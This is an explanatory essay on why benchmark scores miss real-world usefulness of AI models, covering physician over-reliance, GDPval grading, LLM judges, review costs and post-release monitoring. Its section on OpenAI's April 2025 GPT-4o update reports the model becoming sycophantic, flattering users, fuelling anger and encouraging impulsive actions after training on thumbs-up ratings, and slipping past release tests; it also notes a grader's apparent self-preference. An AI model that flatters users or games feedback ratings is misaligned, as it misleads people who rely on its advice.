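Tests of a model alone don't measure how people use its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 pairs of decisions about dermatology questions with support from an LLM. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

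Both results can be true at once. If the model is right on a share m of questions, the physicians' accuracy with its help is

ms + (1 − m)t

where s is how often they are right when the model is right, and t is how often they are right when it is wrong. A benchmark measures only m. In this study, the model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

Suppose hospital staff are choosing between two models. The first is right 86% of the time, but its mistakes are convincing, so doctors correct only 20% of them. The second is right 82% of the time, and doctors correct 60% of its wrong answers, perhaps because the citations obviously don't support them. If doctors keep 95% of the correct answers from either model, they are right 84.5% of the time with the first and 88.7% with the second, even though the first scores higher on the benchmark.

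Evaluators could have another LLM play the doctor, as one plays the customer in τ-bench, but the resulting values for s and t would describe how readily the second LLM relies on the first. A tired doctor may rely on it more or less readily. Doctors may also change their habits after months of working with a model that is usually right, and a short study can miss this even if it uses real doctors.

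### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, along with the finished work. Other experts then compared a model's version with the human one, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5.

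In each comparison, a grader gives 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between an expert's score H and the automated grader's score A is the average of

1 − |H − A|

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures are fairly low, since a grader that called everything a tie would get at least 50%. The automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which may be self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they still recommend grading by human experts.

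Agreement is much higher when graders apply specific criteria. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures agreement the same way, but on individual pass-or-fail criteria for 50 professional tasks. Its automated grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Most of the difference from GDPval is probably because people agree more easily on whether a report contains a particular figure than on which of two reports is better. The result is good evidence that the grader applies the criteria correctly, but it doesn't show that a client would be happy with a report that meets them.

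Even a few grading errors matter when a task passes only if every criterion is met. A legal benchmark from the company Harvey has a median of 55 criteria per task. If a grader disagreed with people on 3.8% of criteria, each independently, it would disagree on at least one criterion in about 88% of tasks that size. Errors tend to cluster in practice, so the share would be lower, but all-or-nothing scoring still needs a much more accurate grader than averaging the criteria does.

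Harvey's own studies also found a problem with the criteria. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, when experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive answers, invented claims were a major reason for their choice. The current version, which Artificial Analysis runs, therefore gives zero to any work containing a serious invented claim, however many criteria it meets. The check covers only claims about the case documents, not citations to case law or statutes, so it wouldn't catch an invented precedent.

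Judges can also grade human work well but do badly on the AI work they are supposed to grade. *BenGER* (2026) tested this on answers to problems in German law. The LLM judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, while the highest and lowest human scores for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini passed a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert when the answers were written by people, but failed it when they were written by LLMs. A legal publisher that validated the judge on old student answers would have trusted it too much.

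The best-known current version of the GDPval ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses no human graders. It compares models with one another, and one of three LLM judges decides each comparison. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The 95% intervals are about ±26 points, so the three are practically tied. The ranking doesn't compare models with human work, so it can't show whether any of them is as good as a professional.

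### The cost of checking the work

A win rate also leaves out the time it takes to find out whether the work is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for someone who asks a model once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, w the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and H the time a professional needs without help. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total is about 360 minutes.

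GPT-5 produced output 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Using GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the professional down. The break-even win rate is R divided by H, or about 27%.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that people start again from scratch, when they could often repair the model's work, and that human work needs no review. It is too optimistic in assuming that the reviewer always notices bad work, and it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries (less than 2% of all its work) catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like an incorrect diagnosis. The win rate counts these failures the same as losses due to ugly formatting.

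Rare mistakes can determine whether a system is worth using. By the same method, GPT-5 would save about $54 on a task that normally costs $361. If one bad result in 1,000 tasks got past the reviewer and cost $54,000, it would cancel the saving. A test with 220 tasks probably wouldn't include a case that rare.

GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants. An agent that could ask questions might do better, so tests with a single attempt can underestimate a system as well as overestimate it.

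### When rankings hold up

A benchmark can overstate how often models succeed and still rank them correctly, and METR's maintainer study gives some evidence of this. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half of the time, measuring length by the time a human would need.

| Model | According to the tests | According to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
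| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns, so choosing the model with the best test score would have been right. GPT-5 drops from second to joint last, apparently because its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the order in the middle means little.

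Human experts in GDPval preferred newer OpenAI models more often, in line with the rise in benchmark scores over the same period. They chose GPT-4o's work over a professional's 12.5% of the time, o3's 35.2% and GPT-5's 39.0%. GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with people's most often when one model was much stronger than the other. Benchmarks seem to track usefulness quite well when models differ greatly in ability, and less well when they are similar in strength or have different weaknesses.

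High benchmark scores don't always mean higher productivity, however. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. At the time, the best models solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The trial is old, and a result from one period can't show whether productivity has risen along with scores since then. But it shows that a model can solve many benchmark tasks without speeding up experts on projects they know well.

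### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users also seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI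 decided to release the update because users had responded positively.

The update included a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly relied on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery would do well on it.

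A thumbs-up also records only how someone feels at that moment. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering reply does little harm, but months of them might seriously affect someone who relies on ChatGPT for personal advice, and a check that grades each reply separately can't measure that effect.

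OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a partial fix, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. Afterwards, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early and to give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model.

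Good scores provide very little evidence about a quality that none of the tests measure, so a vague complaint from an experienced tester is a good reason to find its cause and build a test for it. Published cases don't show that testers' instincts are better than metrics, though, because companies rarely publish the ones in which testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine.

### Measuring after release

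The airline can reduce some of these problems with a staged release, in which a small share of customers get the new version of its agent first. This limits the damage if something goes wrong. If the airline chooses the customers at random, it can also compare the new version fairly with the old one. But rare failures may not occur in a small group. If the agent does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it happens at least once, and someone still has to notice it. A larger A/B test of GPT-4o probably wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI wasn't counting sycophantic replies.

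Staff can also keep labelling random samples of real conversations, in which customers are vague and change their minds. Privacy is the main difficulty. The conversations may include card numbers or reasons for travel such as an illness, and removing these details can remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If customers can refuse to have their conversations read, the ones who agree may not be typical. Privacy also limits testing before release. For example, GDPval leaves out tasks that require access to personal information.

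For refunds, the airline could get the most direct evidence by recording whether the money reached the customer's card, whether the customer disputed the charge with the bank, and whether they contacted the airline again within 30 days. These measures don't depend on how convincing the agent sounded. However, the results take weeks to collect, and the airline may have changed the agent several times by then, so it has to record which version handled each conversation. Some outcomes are also ambiguous, because a customer who doesn't contact the airline again may have given up.

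Comparing the outcomes of two versions of an AI agent can be misleading when they handle different kinds of cases. If an airline trusts the new version more and sends it more of the complicated refunds, the new version could have worse outcomes overall even if it handles those refunds better than the old one would.

| | Simple refunds resolved | Complicated refunds resolved | All refunds resolved |
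|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 91.5% |
| New agent | 485 of 500 (97%) | 325 of 500 (65%) | 81.0% |

The new agent is better at both kinds of refund but looks more than 10 points worse overall. The airline could compare the two kinds separately, but the cases may also differ in ways it doesn't know about. Randomly assigning customers to the two versions avoids the problem, as long as the airline does it before anyone sees how complicated a case is.

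Customer ratings are quick and inexpensive to collect, so the airline will probably want to use them too. It should first check them against outcomes, since customers can be satisfied with an agent that has failed. If refunds are missing as often after five-star conversations as after three-star ones, the ratings reflect the agent's manner but don't show whether customers got their refunds.
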